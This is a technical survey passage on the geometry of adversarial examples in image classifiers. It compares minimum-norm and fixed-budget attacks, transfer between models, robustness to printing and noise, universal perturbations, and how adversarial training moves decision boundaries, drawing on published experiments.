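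Researchers have also begun to apply the Fisher matrix to language models. *Prompt Geometry* (2026) cites a study of GPT-2, an early language model, in which only a few per cent of the dimensions of an internal layer had much effect on the output probabilities. Fisher sensitivity is easier to apply to these models than boundary distance, because their internal values vary continuously even though words don't. But a sensitive direction in those values may not match any change of wording an attacker could make.

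## Greatest error within a budget, and what lies past the boundary

A minimal perturbation stops where the label changes, so at its endpoint the network is almost undecided between two classes. *Wild Patterns* calls it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed, arguing that an attacker with a fixed budget for changing an input will use all of it to make the error as confident as possible. An attacker may also want the error to persist when the input is noisy or photographed, or to occur on a model whose weights are secret. The weakest direction would then be the one that leads to the worst error within the budget, which may not be the direction to the nearest boundary.

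### The fixed-budget problem

Take an input x that the network classifies correctly. Let m(r) be the highest rival logit at x + r minus the logit of the correct class. This margin is negative while the label is right and positive once it is wrong. A fixed-budget attack with budget ε solves

maximise m(r) subject to ‖r‖ ≤ ε

*Wild Patterns* uses this objective, while many other attacks maximise the network's training loss, usually cross-entropy. The standard method for both is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, also used to generate images for adversarial training. It works as follows:

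1. Start at x or at a random point within the budget.
2. Take a small step that increases the loss. In ℓ∞, this is a small fast gradient sign step.
3. If the step left the permitted region, move to the nearest point inside it. In ℓ∞, this means cutting every pixel's change back to at most ε. In ℓ2, it means shortening the whole change to length ε.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.

In the parabola example, PGD starting from (0, 0.1) with an ℓ2 budget of 1 and small steps first moves in the same direction as DeepFool. It continues after the label changes until it reaches the edge of the budget, then moves along that circle to (0.45, 0.99), where the margin is 0.44. The direction from the original point to this endpoint is 7 degrees from the shortest path to the boundary, compared with 45 degrees for DeepFool's. But if PGD starts far enough to the other side, it moves the opposite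 way along the circle and ends at a margin of only 0.09, so it usually needs several random starts.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 starting points on each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images to test how much the starting point matters. For each image, the final losses were close together, with no outliers, although the endpoints were far apart. They conjecture that no attack using only gradients will do much better, but accept that isolated points with a much higher loss may exist. Some of the perturbations were more than 90 degrees from the gradient at the original image, so the first step can be a poor guide to the final direction.

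Zhang and colleagues, who introduced MarginAttack, explain why the fixed-budget problem is easier than finding the minimal perturbation. The perturbations within the budget form a simple shape, such as a ball or a cube, and an attack that steps outside it can return with one short calculation. A minimum-norm attack must instead stay within the set of mislabelled inputs, which has no known simple description.

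### Where the two problems agree

An input is breakable within ε if some change of size at most ε makes the network mislabel it. This is true exactly when the boundary distance d is at most ε, counting a tie between two classes as an error. The proof has two short parts:

- If a change of size at most ε causes an error, the smallest change that does so can't be larger. Therefore d ≤ ε.
- If d ≤ ε, the minimal perturbation fits within the budget, and it causes an error.

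An exact fixed-budget solver finds a margin of zero or more if and only if some change within the budget ε causes an error. An exact minimum-norm solver finds d, the size of the smallest such change. Both therefore give the same robust accuracy at ε, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which d exceeds ε.

The two problems also have the same solutions when the budget equals d. The greatest margin is then exactly zero, and only minimal perturbations reach it. If the greatest margin were positive, a slightly smaller change would also cause an error, which is impossible because d is the smallest size that can.

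The argument depends on maximising the margin. With three or more classes, the change that maximises cross-entropy can leave the label intact even when another change within the budget would flip it. Suppose that, with three classes, one change puts both rivals' logits 0.1 below the correct class's, while another puts one rival 0.1 above the correct class and the other 5 below it. The first change lowers the correct class's probability to 0.36, but each rival has only 0.32, so the label stays the same. The second change flips the label, although the correct class keeps a probability of 0.47. An exact solver for cross-entropy would return the first change and wrongly report that the input is robust.

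### Where they part

Suppose the logits are linear and two rival classes lie in perpendicular directions. Class A trails the correct class by 0.18, and the gradient of that gap has length 0.2, so A's boundary is 0.18/0.2 = 0.90 away. Class B trails by 9.5 with a gradient of length 10, so its boundary is 0.95 away. The best margin that a rival can reach within a budget ε is ε times the length of its gradient, minus its initial gap:

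| Budget | Margin towards A | Margin towards B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.004 | −0.30 |
| 0.95 | 0.010 | 0.00 |
| 1.00 | 0.020 | 0.50 |
| 1.50 | 0.120 | 5.50 |

A minimum-norm attack picks direction A because that direction crosses the boundary first. A fixed-budget attack with a budget of 1.0 picks direction B, where the margin is 25 times as large. Both attacks correctly show that the input is breakable within 1.0, so they give the same robust accuracy even though they identify different weakest directions.

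The answer to the fixed-budget problem also depends on the budget, and here it switches from A to B at a budget of about 0.951. At very large budgets, the initial gaps hardly matter, and the answer is the class with the longest gradient, however far away its boundary is.

A large margin doesn't make an error robust to every disturbance. At a budget of 1.0, the endpoint towards A is 0.10 past its boundary, while the endpoint towards B is 0.05 past. A disturbance that pushes the image straight back by 0.06 would restore the correct label at B but not at A. Lowering the rival's logit by 0.1, as a switch to a slightly different model might, would restore the label at A but not at B. Noise in the image is more like the first disturbance.

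### Confidence and transfer to other models

Carlini and Wagner's attack has a confidence setting, κ. When κ is above zero, the penalty keeps falling past a tie until the target class leads by κ. In the earlier linear example, where the gap was 10 and its gradient had length 5, raising κ from 0 to 20 lengthens the perturbation from 2 to (10 + 20)/5 = 6.

They tested the effect on transfer, the success of an adversarial example on a model other than the one it was made for. They trained two MNIST networks, each on half of the training images, then attacked one and tested the adversarial examples on the other. As κ increased from 0 to 20, the success rate rose linearly to nearly 100%. When the second network had been trained with defensive distillation, the rate reached 100% only at κ = 40.

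These results support the objection to minimal perturbations, but they don't separate the effect of confidence from the effect of size. A higher κ also produces a larger perturbation, and a minimal perturbation scaled up to the same size might have transferred just as well.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, give a formula that helps to explain why length matters. The attacker trains a substitute, or surrogate, and attacks that instead of the real target. If the target's loss is roughly linear, an ℓ2 perturbation of length ε that follows the surrogate's gradient raises the target's loss by

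ε × (length of the target's gradient) × (cosine of the angle between the two gradients)

The last factor works like the cosine rule for distances. If two linear models both have a boundary at distance 1 but their gradients are 60 degrees apart, a perturbation that barely fools the surrogate has to be twice as long to make up for the error in direction and fool the target.

Experiments by Demontis and colleagues also suggest that the nearest boundary of a complex model may be peculiar to that model. They trained classifiers to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, using 5,900 images for the targets and a separate 5,900 for the surrogates. For each of several learning algorithms, they compared a simpler model with a more complex one. Attacks on the simpler surrogates transferred better on average, even when the surrogates had only a fifth of the training data. Yet those surrogates needed larger changes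 to the image before they made mistakes themselves. Demontis and colleagues explain that the loss of a complex model changes abruptly, which creates points closer to the original image where an attack can succeed. Another model may have no boundary near those points.

All these transfer tests used fixed-budget attacks that maximise confidence. Demontis and colleagues rely on earlier work, including Carlini and Wagner's experiments, for the claim that minimal perturbations transfer worse.

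Some targets misclassify inputs after tiny changes, whichever model the attacker used. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, did badly on the digits. One tree decided between 8 and 9 partly by checking whether a single pixel exceeded 0.002, and an attack made on another model raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An ℓ2 attack changes almost every pixel, so it is likely to cross a threshold like this in most trees. Forests that detected Android malware were much more robust to ℓ1 attacks, which changed only a few features of each app.

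The measure of confidence also matters. In *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018) made adversarial examples on one ImageNet network, VGG-16, and tested them on another, ResNet-50. The probability of the wrong class reached 100% almost at once, while its logit and the transfer rate kept rising. In a second test, they raised the logits of two wrong classes together. The probability of the predicted class then stayed at about 0.6, because the two classes shared the total probability, but transfer still improved.

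The example with classes A and B has the same problem. At a budget of 1.0, the wrong label has a probability of 0.50 at A's endpoint and 0.47 at B's, although B's margin over the correct class is far larger. A third class has some of the probability at B's endpoint. The margin over the correct class is the better measure for an attacker who would accept any wrong label.

### The neighbourhood of a barely crossing example

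In *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, He, Li and Song (2018) examined the region around adversarial examples that had only just crossed the boundary. They made these examples with the Carlini-Wagner attack at κ = 0, then moved away from each one in about 1,000 random directions until the label changed again. For the examples they plotted, a small step in nearly every direction led back to the original class.

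Curvature can explain why most random steps from a minimal perturbation return to the original class. If the boundary were flat, only about half would. Paiton and colleagues found that in normally trained networks the boundary bends away from the original image on average, so the region with the wrong label bulges towards the image. A minimal perturbation ends at the tip of this bulge, where most sideways steps leave it. If the average radius of curvature is R, a random step of length R/14 in a space with as many dimensions as a CIFAR-10 image returns to the original class about 98% of the time. Only a tiny part of such a step points along the normal, and the boundary's bend over the sideways part usually outweighs it.

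He and colleagues also tested how robust these examples are to noise by adding random noise to each image 100 times and taking the most common label. The table gives the accuracy of this vote and the average size of the perturbations, measured as the root-mean-square change per pixel value. MNIST pixels run from 0 to 1 and CIFAR-10 pixels from 0 to 255.

| Images | MNIST: size | MNIST: accuracy | CIFAR-10: size | CIFAR-10: accuracy |
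|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0 | 99% | 0 | 93% |
| Barely crossing | 0.073 | 95% | 0.82 | 71% |
| Optimised to withstand noise | 0.158 | 1% | 1.13 | 5% |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.219 | 16% | 8.00 | 16% |

Without the vote, the networks mislabelled every barely crossing example. The noise therefore undid most of these attacks while hardly affecting ordinary images. But the noise was typically about 2.4 times as large as the barely crossing perturbations on MNIST and 3.6 times as large on CIFAR-10. A preliminary test on 450 ImageNet images gave a similar result, with the vote correct for 64% of the barely crossing examples and 66% of the unaltered images.

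In some cases, perturbations needed little extra length to survive the noise. On CIFAR-10, those optimised to withstand noise were 37% longer than those that barely crossed the boundary. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, they were 7% longer, and the accuracy of the vote fell from 79% to 5%. Reaching high confidence required much longer perturbations. With κ = 40, the Carlini-Wagner perturbations were about three times as long as the barely crossing ones on MNIST and three and a half times as long on CIFAR-10. On the adversarially trained networks, the attack reached that confidence for only 28% of MNIST images and 73% of CIFAR-10 images.

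Lengthening a minimal perturbation can also produce an error that survives the vote. He and colleagues cite tests by Cao and Gong, who had proposed the vote as a defence. Doubling the length of Carlini-Wagner's ℓ2 perturbations on MNIST produced such errors in 63% of cases, and multiplying its ℓ∞ perturbations on CIFAR-10 by 2.8 did so in 85%. The direction of a small perturbation can therefore lead to errors that survive the vote, even when the original perturbation's error does not.

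### Printing and photographing

A camera changes an image in more ways than random noise does. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) describes an experiment in which adversarial ImageNet images were printed on an office printer, photographed with a phone and classified by Inception v3. The experiment used 102 images for each combination of attack and budget. One group of images was chosen at random, and the other contained only images that the network had classified correctly before the attack and mislabelled with a probability of at least 0.8 after it.

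The table shows how often photographing a successful adversarial image restored the correct label. The ℓ∞ budgets assume pixel values from 0 to 255. The iterative attack is essentially PGD without a random start.

| Attack and images | Budget 16 | Budget 8 | Budget 4 | Budget 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, random | 12.5% | 33.3% | 46.7% | 61.1% |
| Fast gradient sign, confident errors | 5.1% | 14.6% | 32.4% | 49.5% |
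| Iterative, random | 40.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% | 71.7% |
| Iterative, confident errors | 60.0% | 64.7% | 77.5% | 80.8% |

Photography undid more of the attacks when the budget was smaller, so minimal perturbations would probably do badly in this test. This is an extrapolation because every attack in the experiment used a fixed budget.

The results on confidence support the objection less. Confident errors survived better than random ones under the fast gradient sign method but worse under the iterative attack. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks produce confident errors through subtle pixel patterns that printing and photography destroy. Some of the differences may be chance, because the percentages for the random groups exclude images that the network already got wrong or that the attack failed to change, and so are based on fewer images. Still, a search for the greatest error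 within a budget can produce a very confident error that is also easy to undo, as direction B was when something pushed the image back.

How often the correct label is restored also depends on the type of disturbance. At a budget of 16, changes in brightness and contrast restored fewer than 5% of labels for the two attacks in the table, while blur, noise and JPEG compression restored up to 80–90% for iterative attacks. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) reports that changing the distance between the camera and the object severely disrupted most attacks. But *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that examples optimised to withstand random noise also withstood other image transformations much better than ordinary ones. An attacker who needs an error to survive disturbances should therefore optimise for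 that directly, since neither the smallest change nor the greatest confidence guarantees it.

These experiments date from 2016 to 2018, and most used small networks, so their exact percentages are weak evidence about newer models. An example that barely crosses the boundary is still fragile, for geometric reasons that don't depend on the network's age.

### Why measure the boundary distance at all

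The main practical argument for minimum-norm attacks is that one run measures robustness at every budget. Suppose that, of ten correctly classified images, five lie 0.1 from the decision boundary and five lie 1.9 from it. Robust accuracy is then 50% at budgets of 0.5 and 1.0, and 0% at 2.0. A fixed-budget attack needs a separate run for each budget.

*Wild Patterns* objects that minimal perturbations can provide guarantees only against an average amount of change. This is fair for studies that report only the average, which is 1.0 in this example and hides the five fragile images. It doesn't apply to the full list of distances, which contains the same information as a curve of accuracy against budget. With real attacks, neither approach guarantees anything, because both can miss errors.

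Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches by testing MarginAttack and PGD at four ℓ∞ thresholds on each of three datasets. MarginAttack had the higher success rate in all twelve comparisons, by 2 to 4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by at most 1.5 on MNIST and ImageNet. It succeeded on 11.16% of images against an adversarially trained MNIST network at a threshold of 0.3. The best fixed-budget attack on the network's public leaderboard reached 11.21%, and PGD on cross-entropy reached 10.38%.

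However, a minimum-norm attack isn't always faster than running a fixed-budget attack at several budgets. For one batch of ImageNet images, a single run took 249 seconds with MarginAttack and 46 seconds with PGD, so PGD could test five budgets in less time. On CIFAR-10, the times were 51 and 33 seconds, so MarginAttack was faster than testing two budgets with PGD. Minimum-norm attacks also aren't always more accurate. In AttackBench, the fixed-budget attack APGD did best in ℓ∞.

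The other part of the reply is that Szegedy and colleagues looked for minimal perturbations to study how unstable networks are. *Wild Patterns* accepts them for that purpose but recommends high-confidence attacks for security tests. Boundary distance doesn't depend on a chosen budget or a particular definition of the worst error, whereas a fixed-budget attack needs both. The example with classes A and B shows that changing the budget alone can reverse the result.

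Some attackers also need only an example that barely crosses the decision boundary. If a filter admits every file it labels harmless, an attacker who knows the exact model and can get an altered file to the filter intact gains nothing from a larger margin. A larger margin helps when the attacker is unsure of the model or can't control what happens to the input before it reaches the model.

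## One weak direction or many

A minimum-norm attack returns one perturbation per image. If the boundary is almost as near in many other directions, protecting the model only in the direction the attack found achieves little. To count weak directions, researchers look for perturbations at right angles to one another, so that none is a slightly altered copy of another.

### How many weak directions a flat boundary has

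Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, proved that at most 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of α or more with the gradient, because the squares of these cosines add up to at most 1. A perturbation of length ε reaches a flat boundary at distance R if its cosine with the boundary's normal is at least R/ε, so up to (ε/R)² mutually perpendicular directions can reach the boundary. With R = 1, the same classifier has up to 9 such directions when ε = 3 and up to 36 when ε = 6.

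On MNIST, with an ℓ2 budget of 5, they found an average of 44 directions per image that fooled a fully connected network, and more than 200 for the most vulnerable images. About 25 of the 44 also fooled a second network. For a pair of convolutional networks, they found 15 directions on average, of which about 2 fooled both.

A perturbation budget of 5 is large, since Carlini-Wagner perturbations on another small MNIST network averaged about 1.4. A single flat boundary 0.75 away would be enough to produce 44 directions, so finding 44 isn't evidence that the boundary is close in several unrelated places.

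Paiton and colleagues also object that Tramèr and colleagues constructed perpendicular perturbations but then clipped pixel values to the valid range, which changes the angles between the perturbations. When Paiton and colleagues checked 100 MNIST images, no pair of perturbations was still exactly perpendicular.

The number of perpendicular adversarial directions also grows with the perturbation budget in ℓ∞. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) gives a way to build k perpendicular sign vectors that each have a cosine of 1/√k with the gradient's signs. When k is 4, each vector matches 75% of those signs. If the boundary is flat and all the weights have the same size, moving along any of these four vectors reaches the boundary at twice the shortest ℓ∞ distance.

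### Fifty directions in order of distance

Paiton and colleagues first search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, then for the smallest one that does so in a direction perpendicular to the first, then for the smallest one perpendicular to both, and so on. A constrained optimiser keeps the perturbations perpendicular and the perturbed images within the valid pixel range during the search, so the perturbations don't need correcting afterwards.

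This search is a stricter test than the earlier count. On a single flat boundary, it would find only one direction, because no path perpendicular to the normal crosses the boundary. In a classifier with ten classes and linear logits, each input has nine rival classes, so the search would find at most nine directions.

Paiton and colleagues found 50 directions for each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class. They did this for a ResNet-50 and a larger WideResNet, using a normally trained and an adversarially trained version of each. For the two ResNet-50 networks, the table gives the percentage of images that keep their label after a step of a given ℓ2 length along four of the directions. Both networks classified all 100 images correctly before the step.

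| Training and step length | Direction 1 | Direction 2 | Direction 5 | Direction 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, 0.10 | 54 | 66 | 83 | 88 |
| Normal, 0.25 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Adversarial, 0.50 | 72 | 93 | 96 | 96 |
| Adversarial, 1.00 | 40 | 60 | 72 | 81 |
| Adversarial, 2.00 | 3 | 6 | 15 | 19 |

Interpolating between these lengths gives a median distance on the normally trained network of roughly 0.11 for direction 1 and 0.17 for direction 10. On the adversarially trained network, the medians are about 0.84 and 1.5. The median distance is therefore about 60% to 80% longer along direction 10 than along direction 1.

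Paiton and colleagues describe the boundary as only marginally farther away throughout a large subspace, which seems too strong for these figures. Most of the growth in distance comes in the first few directions, and the distance then rises slowly up to the fiftieth. But the tenth direction is still very weak compared with a random one, along which a flat boundary would be about 55 times as far away as along the normal.

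Paiton and colleagues also sampled between these directions. In each subspace, they drew 100 random combinations of the directions found so far and located the boundary along each one. The distance to the boundary usually changed smoothly, although for some images it was much greater between two directions than along either of them. The average distances may be too low because the researchers counted a boundary point only if it lay within the valid pixel range, and a distant point is more likely to fall outside it. In some subspaces, this rule left as few as 40% of the sampled directions for the normally trained network and 60% for the adversarially trained one.

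They point out that the search is greedy and its distances are upper bounds. They expect better methods to refine the measurements without changing the conclusions.

Greedy errors could also create weak directions that an exact search wouldn't find. If the first perturbation misses the true normal, later directions can still contain part of it. Such errors are unlikely to explain the whole result. If ten perpendicular directions all reached the same flat boundary at the distances measured on the normally trained network, that boundary would be only about 0.05 away, less than half the first distance found. The best attacks on another normally trained CIFAR-10 network found a median distance of 0.09.

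Several rival classes contribute to the 50 directions. Adversarial training spread the directions more evenly over the rivals for eight of the ten original classes on the ResNet-50 and for six on the WideResNet.

The search was harder on MNIST, where it found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of images. Paiton and colleagues think this is because most digit pixels are already at or near the limits of the valid range.

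### How the boundary bends

A curved boundary can be close even in a direction at right angles to the shortest path. Suppose the boundary is a circle of radius ρ around the region with the original label, and the image is inside it, at distance R from the nearest point on the circle. The distance to the circle at right angles to the shortest path is then √(2ρR − R²). For R = 1, this is 3 when ρ = 5 and about 10 when ρ = 50.

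Paiton and colleagues computed the boundary's principal curvatures for smooth versions of the ResNet-50, at ten boundary points for each of 50 images. These curvatures describe how strongly the boundary bends along each of a set of perpendicular directions within it. At every point, the boundary bent towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. It was much more curved within the subspaces the search had found than within random ones.

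The decision boundary was more curved, on average, at points between an image and its adversarial example than at points on a line between two test images. Adversarial training flattened the boundary in both places, and more so near the images. Training affected curvature and distance much more than the choice of architecture did.

### Random subspaces

An attacker may control only part of the input. *How Many Dimensions Are Required To Find an Adversarial Example* (2023) gives the example of a model with 500 inputs where the attacker can change only 50. The number of dimensions the attacker controls then matters, as well as the weakest direction overall.

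Fawzi and colleagues proved that the smallest perturbation within a random subspace of m dimensions out of d is about √(d/m) times the smallest one overall, provided that the boundary is flat enough. An attacker confined to a random 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation about ten times as large. On four image classifiers, the average ratio was within 10% of this prediction for every subspace size they tested, down to 1% of the dimensions. They estimated both perturbation sizes with a DeepFool-like method. If it overestimates both by a similar factor, the ratio is more reliable than either size.

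In a random 50-dimensional subspace of CIFAR-10 images, the nearest boundary would be about eight times as far away as the nearest one in the full input space. The boundary is much closer than that along the 50 directions of Paiton and colleagues, so a network has many weak directions, but they fill only a small part of the input space.

### Directions that many images share

So far, each image has had its own weak directions. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) searched for a single perturbation that changes the labels of most images. Their algorithm starts with a perturbation v of zero and goes through a set of training images. Whenever an image x keeps its original label after v is added, DeepFool finds a small extra change that flips the label, and the algorithm adds this change to v. If v exceeds the permitted size, the algorithm shrinks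 it to fit. It repeats the process until v changes the labels of enough images.

The resulting perturbations changed the predicted labels of 78% to 94% of new ImageNet images on six networks when their ℓ∞ norm was limited to 10 on a pixel scale from 0 to 255. When their ℓ2 norm was limited to 2,000, they changed 82% to 90%. A random vector of the same ℓ2 norm, tested on one network, changed only 10%.

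A universal perturbation is much longer than the minimal perturbation for a typical image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that random noise would need a length of about 20,000 to fool the network on most images. By the √d rule, the typical minimal perturbation then has a length of about 50, so the universal one is about 40 times as long. The best direction for fooling many images is therefore a poor guide to the weakest direction of each one. It also isn't unique, since processing the training images in different orders gave five universal perturbations that were nearly perpendicular to one another.

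To explain why such perturbations exist, they collected the boundary normals near many images and found that most lay close to a low-dimensional subspace. A random vector of length 2,000 from a 100-dimensional subspace of this kind fooled the classifier on 38% of new images. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) explains theoretically why a perturbation along the main shared direction of the gradients can fool the classifier on many images.

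But 38% is well below the fooling rate of the universal perturbations. In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) argue that curvature explains much of the difference. They used 100 CIFAR-10 images to look for directions in which the boundary bends around many images at once. Random vectors from the subspace of these directions fooled the classifier on nearly 85% of new images, about as many as the original algorithm, which needed at least 2,000 training images. These vectors were a fifth as long as the random noise needed to fool the classifier on most images. The directions are tangent to the boundary at the point nearest each image, so an attack that looks only for boundary normals would tend to miss them.

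Paiton and colleagues dispute the curvature formulas in this line of work. They tested two earlier formulas on spheres, whose curvature is known. On a sphere of radius 1 in ten dimensions, every curvature should be 1. A formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli's later thesis had an average error of about 150. Another, by Poole and colleagues, had an average error of 0.1, which is what nine correct values and one extra zero would give. An extra zero hardly matters among thousands of curvatures. The 2017 analysis describes a different calculation from the thesis, one that does not divide by the gradient's length. Omitting that division changes the size of the curvatures but not their sign, and the argument about shared directions depends mainly on the sign.

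Weak directions are also partly shared between networks. The universal perturbations made for one ImageNet network changed the labels of 39% to 74% of images on the others. Yet *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) reports that the gradients of different networks are almost perpendicular for most images. Both results can hold because a cosine near zero between two gradients can still be well above chance. For a large photograph, a cosine of 0.05 is about 20 times the typical value for two random directions. A network's weakest direction may then be mostly specific to that network, while longer perturbations exploit what the networks have in common.

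### Why the nearest boundary lies off the data

Minimal perturbations usually look like noise instead of features of another class. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, explain this by the shape of the data. Natural images lie on or near a surface (a manifold) with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images. They argue that training first pulls the decision boundary close to this surface, then makes shallow dents (dimples) in the boundary so that it passes just below images of one class and just above images of another. An image therefore has to move much less to cross the boundary by leaving the surface than to reach another class along it.

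They tested this by approximating the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. For each adversarial perturbation, they divided its full length by the length of the part within the surface. They also ran attacks that could move only within the surface and compared their distances with those of ordinary attacks.

| Dataset | Length ratio, random vectors | Length ratio, adversarial perturbations | Distance of attacks within the surface, relative to ordinary attacks |
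|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 |

Shamir and colleagues treat the large distances in the last column as support for their model. But under the cosine rule for a flat boundary, this column should match the one before it, and it nearly does. The ratios for adversarial perturbations are also close to or below those for random vectors. On MNIST and ImageNet, the perturbations were less perpendicular to the surface than random vectors would be. Most directions point away from a surface with few dimensions, so the nearest boundary would usually lie off the data even without dimples.

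The evidence for dimples is stronger on artificial images. When Shamir and colleagues generated images from two kinds of curved surface, the ratios were 33 and 18, compared with about 5 for random vectors. For images from a flat surface, the ratio was 1 because the perturbations stayed within the surface. Training can therefore produce the predicted geometry, but the measurements on natural images don't show that it usually does.

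The attacks within the surface also suggest another meaning of "weakest". They often changed recognisable features, for example by adding a loop to a 7 to make it look like a 9. Someone worried about unusual but natural images may care more about these directions than about the direction of the nearest boundary.

### Does training remove the weakness or move it?

Training a network on its own minimal perturbations is a practical way to test whether its weakness is confined to one direction. If it is, the training should make the network much more robust. If the network has many similarly weak directions, the gain is limited because an attack can use the next weakest one.

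In the 2015 DeepFool paper, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks for five extra passes on images altered by DeepFool. The average boundary distance rose by about 50% on the MNIST networks and 40% on Network in Network. When they doubled or tripled the perturbations before training Network in Network, it became less robust, perhaps because the larger changes made some images ambiguous. They also used DeepFool to measure the distances, so some of the gains could come from changes in DeepFool's measurement error.

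In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) directly maximise the boundary distance, which they call the margin, by training on each image's smallest successful perturbation. Ordinary adversarial training uses the same perturbation budget for every image. They show that this maximises only a lower or an upper bound on the margin, depending on how the budget compares with the margin.

Let F be the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit. If a small update to the network raises F by c at the nearest boundary point, the input's distance to the boundary grows by c divided by the length of F's input gradient there. This holds only while that part of the boundary stays the nearest. If a second part is 2% farther away and the update doesn't affect it, the distance can't grow by more than 2%. To increase the distance further, training must push back each nearby part in turn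 or move many of them together.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues included a network trained with this method in their AutoAttack comparison. With an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, the network classified 67.6% of images correctly under standard AutoAttack and 63.4% under the version that includes SuperDeepFool.

They also trained a WideResNet on SuperDeepFool's perturbations, first using ordinary CIFAR-10 images for 200 passes and then altered images for 60 more. They compared it with a public network of the same design that Rony and colleagues had trained on DDN's perturbations. The table gives the median ℓ2 distance that each of five attacks found:

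| Attack used for testing | Trained with SuperDeepFool | Trained with DDN |
|---|---|---|
| SuperDeepFool | 1.01 | 0.73 |
| DDN | 1.02 | 0.73 |
| FAB | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| ALMA | 1.06 | 0.71 |
| FMN | 1.43 | 1.43 |

Four attacks show a gain of roughly 40%. FMN showed no difference, but its perturbations were much longer than the others', so its estimates are the least accurate for both networks. SuperDeepFool also found the smallest median perturbation on the network trained against it, so it is unlikely that the training merely made that attack less effective.

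The gain is much smaller for the most fragile images. Under AutoAttack with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, the SuperDeepFool-trained network was 0.6 percentage points more accurate than the other network. This is less than its 1.8-point advantage on unaltered images (90.8% against 89.0%). Training seems to have moved the boundary mainly for images that were already more than 0.5 away from it. The difference was larger, at 8.4 points, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

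The new network also responded more linearly to its input. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured how quickly the gradient changes around each image by dividing the largest second derivative there by the length of the gradient. The average was 74 for a normally trained network, 4.3 for the DDN-trained one and 1.7 for their own. This measure is related to boundary curvature but isn't the same thing.

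These results don't show that more accurate minimal perturbations caused the improvement. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues didn't train their own DDN network under matching conditions, so differences in the training schedule, the settings or chance could have contributed. A fair test would change only the attack and repeat the training several times. It would also include a fixed-budget attack such as PGD, to show whether training on the nearest boundary has any advantage.

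Attempts to remove universal perturbations give clearer evidence that training against some weak directions can leave a network vulnerable in others. In the 2016 study, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed ten universal perturbations for VGG-F, an ImageNet network, and trained it for five more passes with one of them added to about half of the images. A newly computed universal perturbation then fooled the network on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7%. Repeating the procedure with ten new perturbations raised the figure to 80.0%, and further rounds never brought it below 76.2%. Their 2017 analysis attributes the remaining vulnerability to the many other shared directions in which the boundary bends around the images. The training was also weak by later standards, because it used a fixed set of perturbations in each round, while modern adversarial training computes new ones as the network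 changes.

Single-step adversarial training can leave a network's decision boundary nearly where it was. Tramèr and colleagues compared an undefended MNIST network with one trained by this method, measuring distances along the direction of an attack on the undefended network. The undefended network's boundary was 1.64 from the input on average, and the two networks' boundaries were only 0.63 apart. For comparison, the boundaries of two undefended networks were 0.32 apart. They conclude that such defences work mainly by masking gradients.

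Stronger adversarial training can improve robustness along many weak directions at once, rather than replacing one weak direction with another. In Paiton and colleagues' ResNet-50 results, it increased the median distance to the boundary about eightfold along the first direction and about ninefold along the tenth. The boundary therefore moved back in all ten directions, although many of them remained weak compared with random ones. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) found a related effect on an adversarially trained MNIST network, where perturbations for different images were less concentrated in a few shared directions.

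However, Paiton and colleagues' network was trained with a fixed budget of 0.5, so we can't tell from its results what training on minimal perturbations would do. Running their search on the networks trained with SuperDeepFool and DDN would show whether the 40% gain extends beyond the nearest direction.
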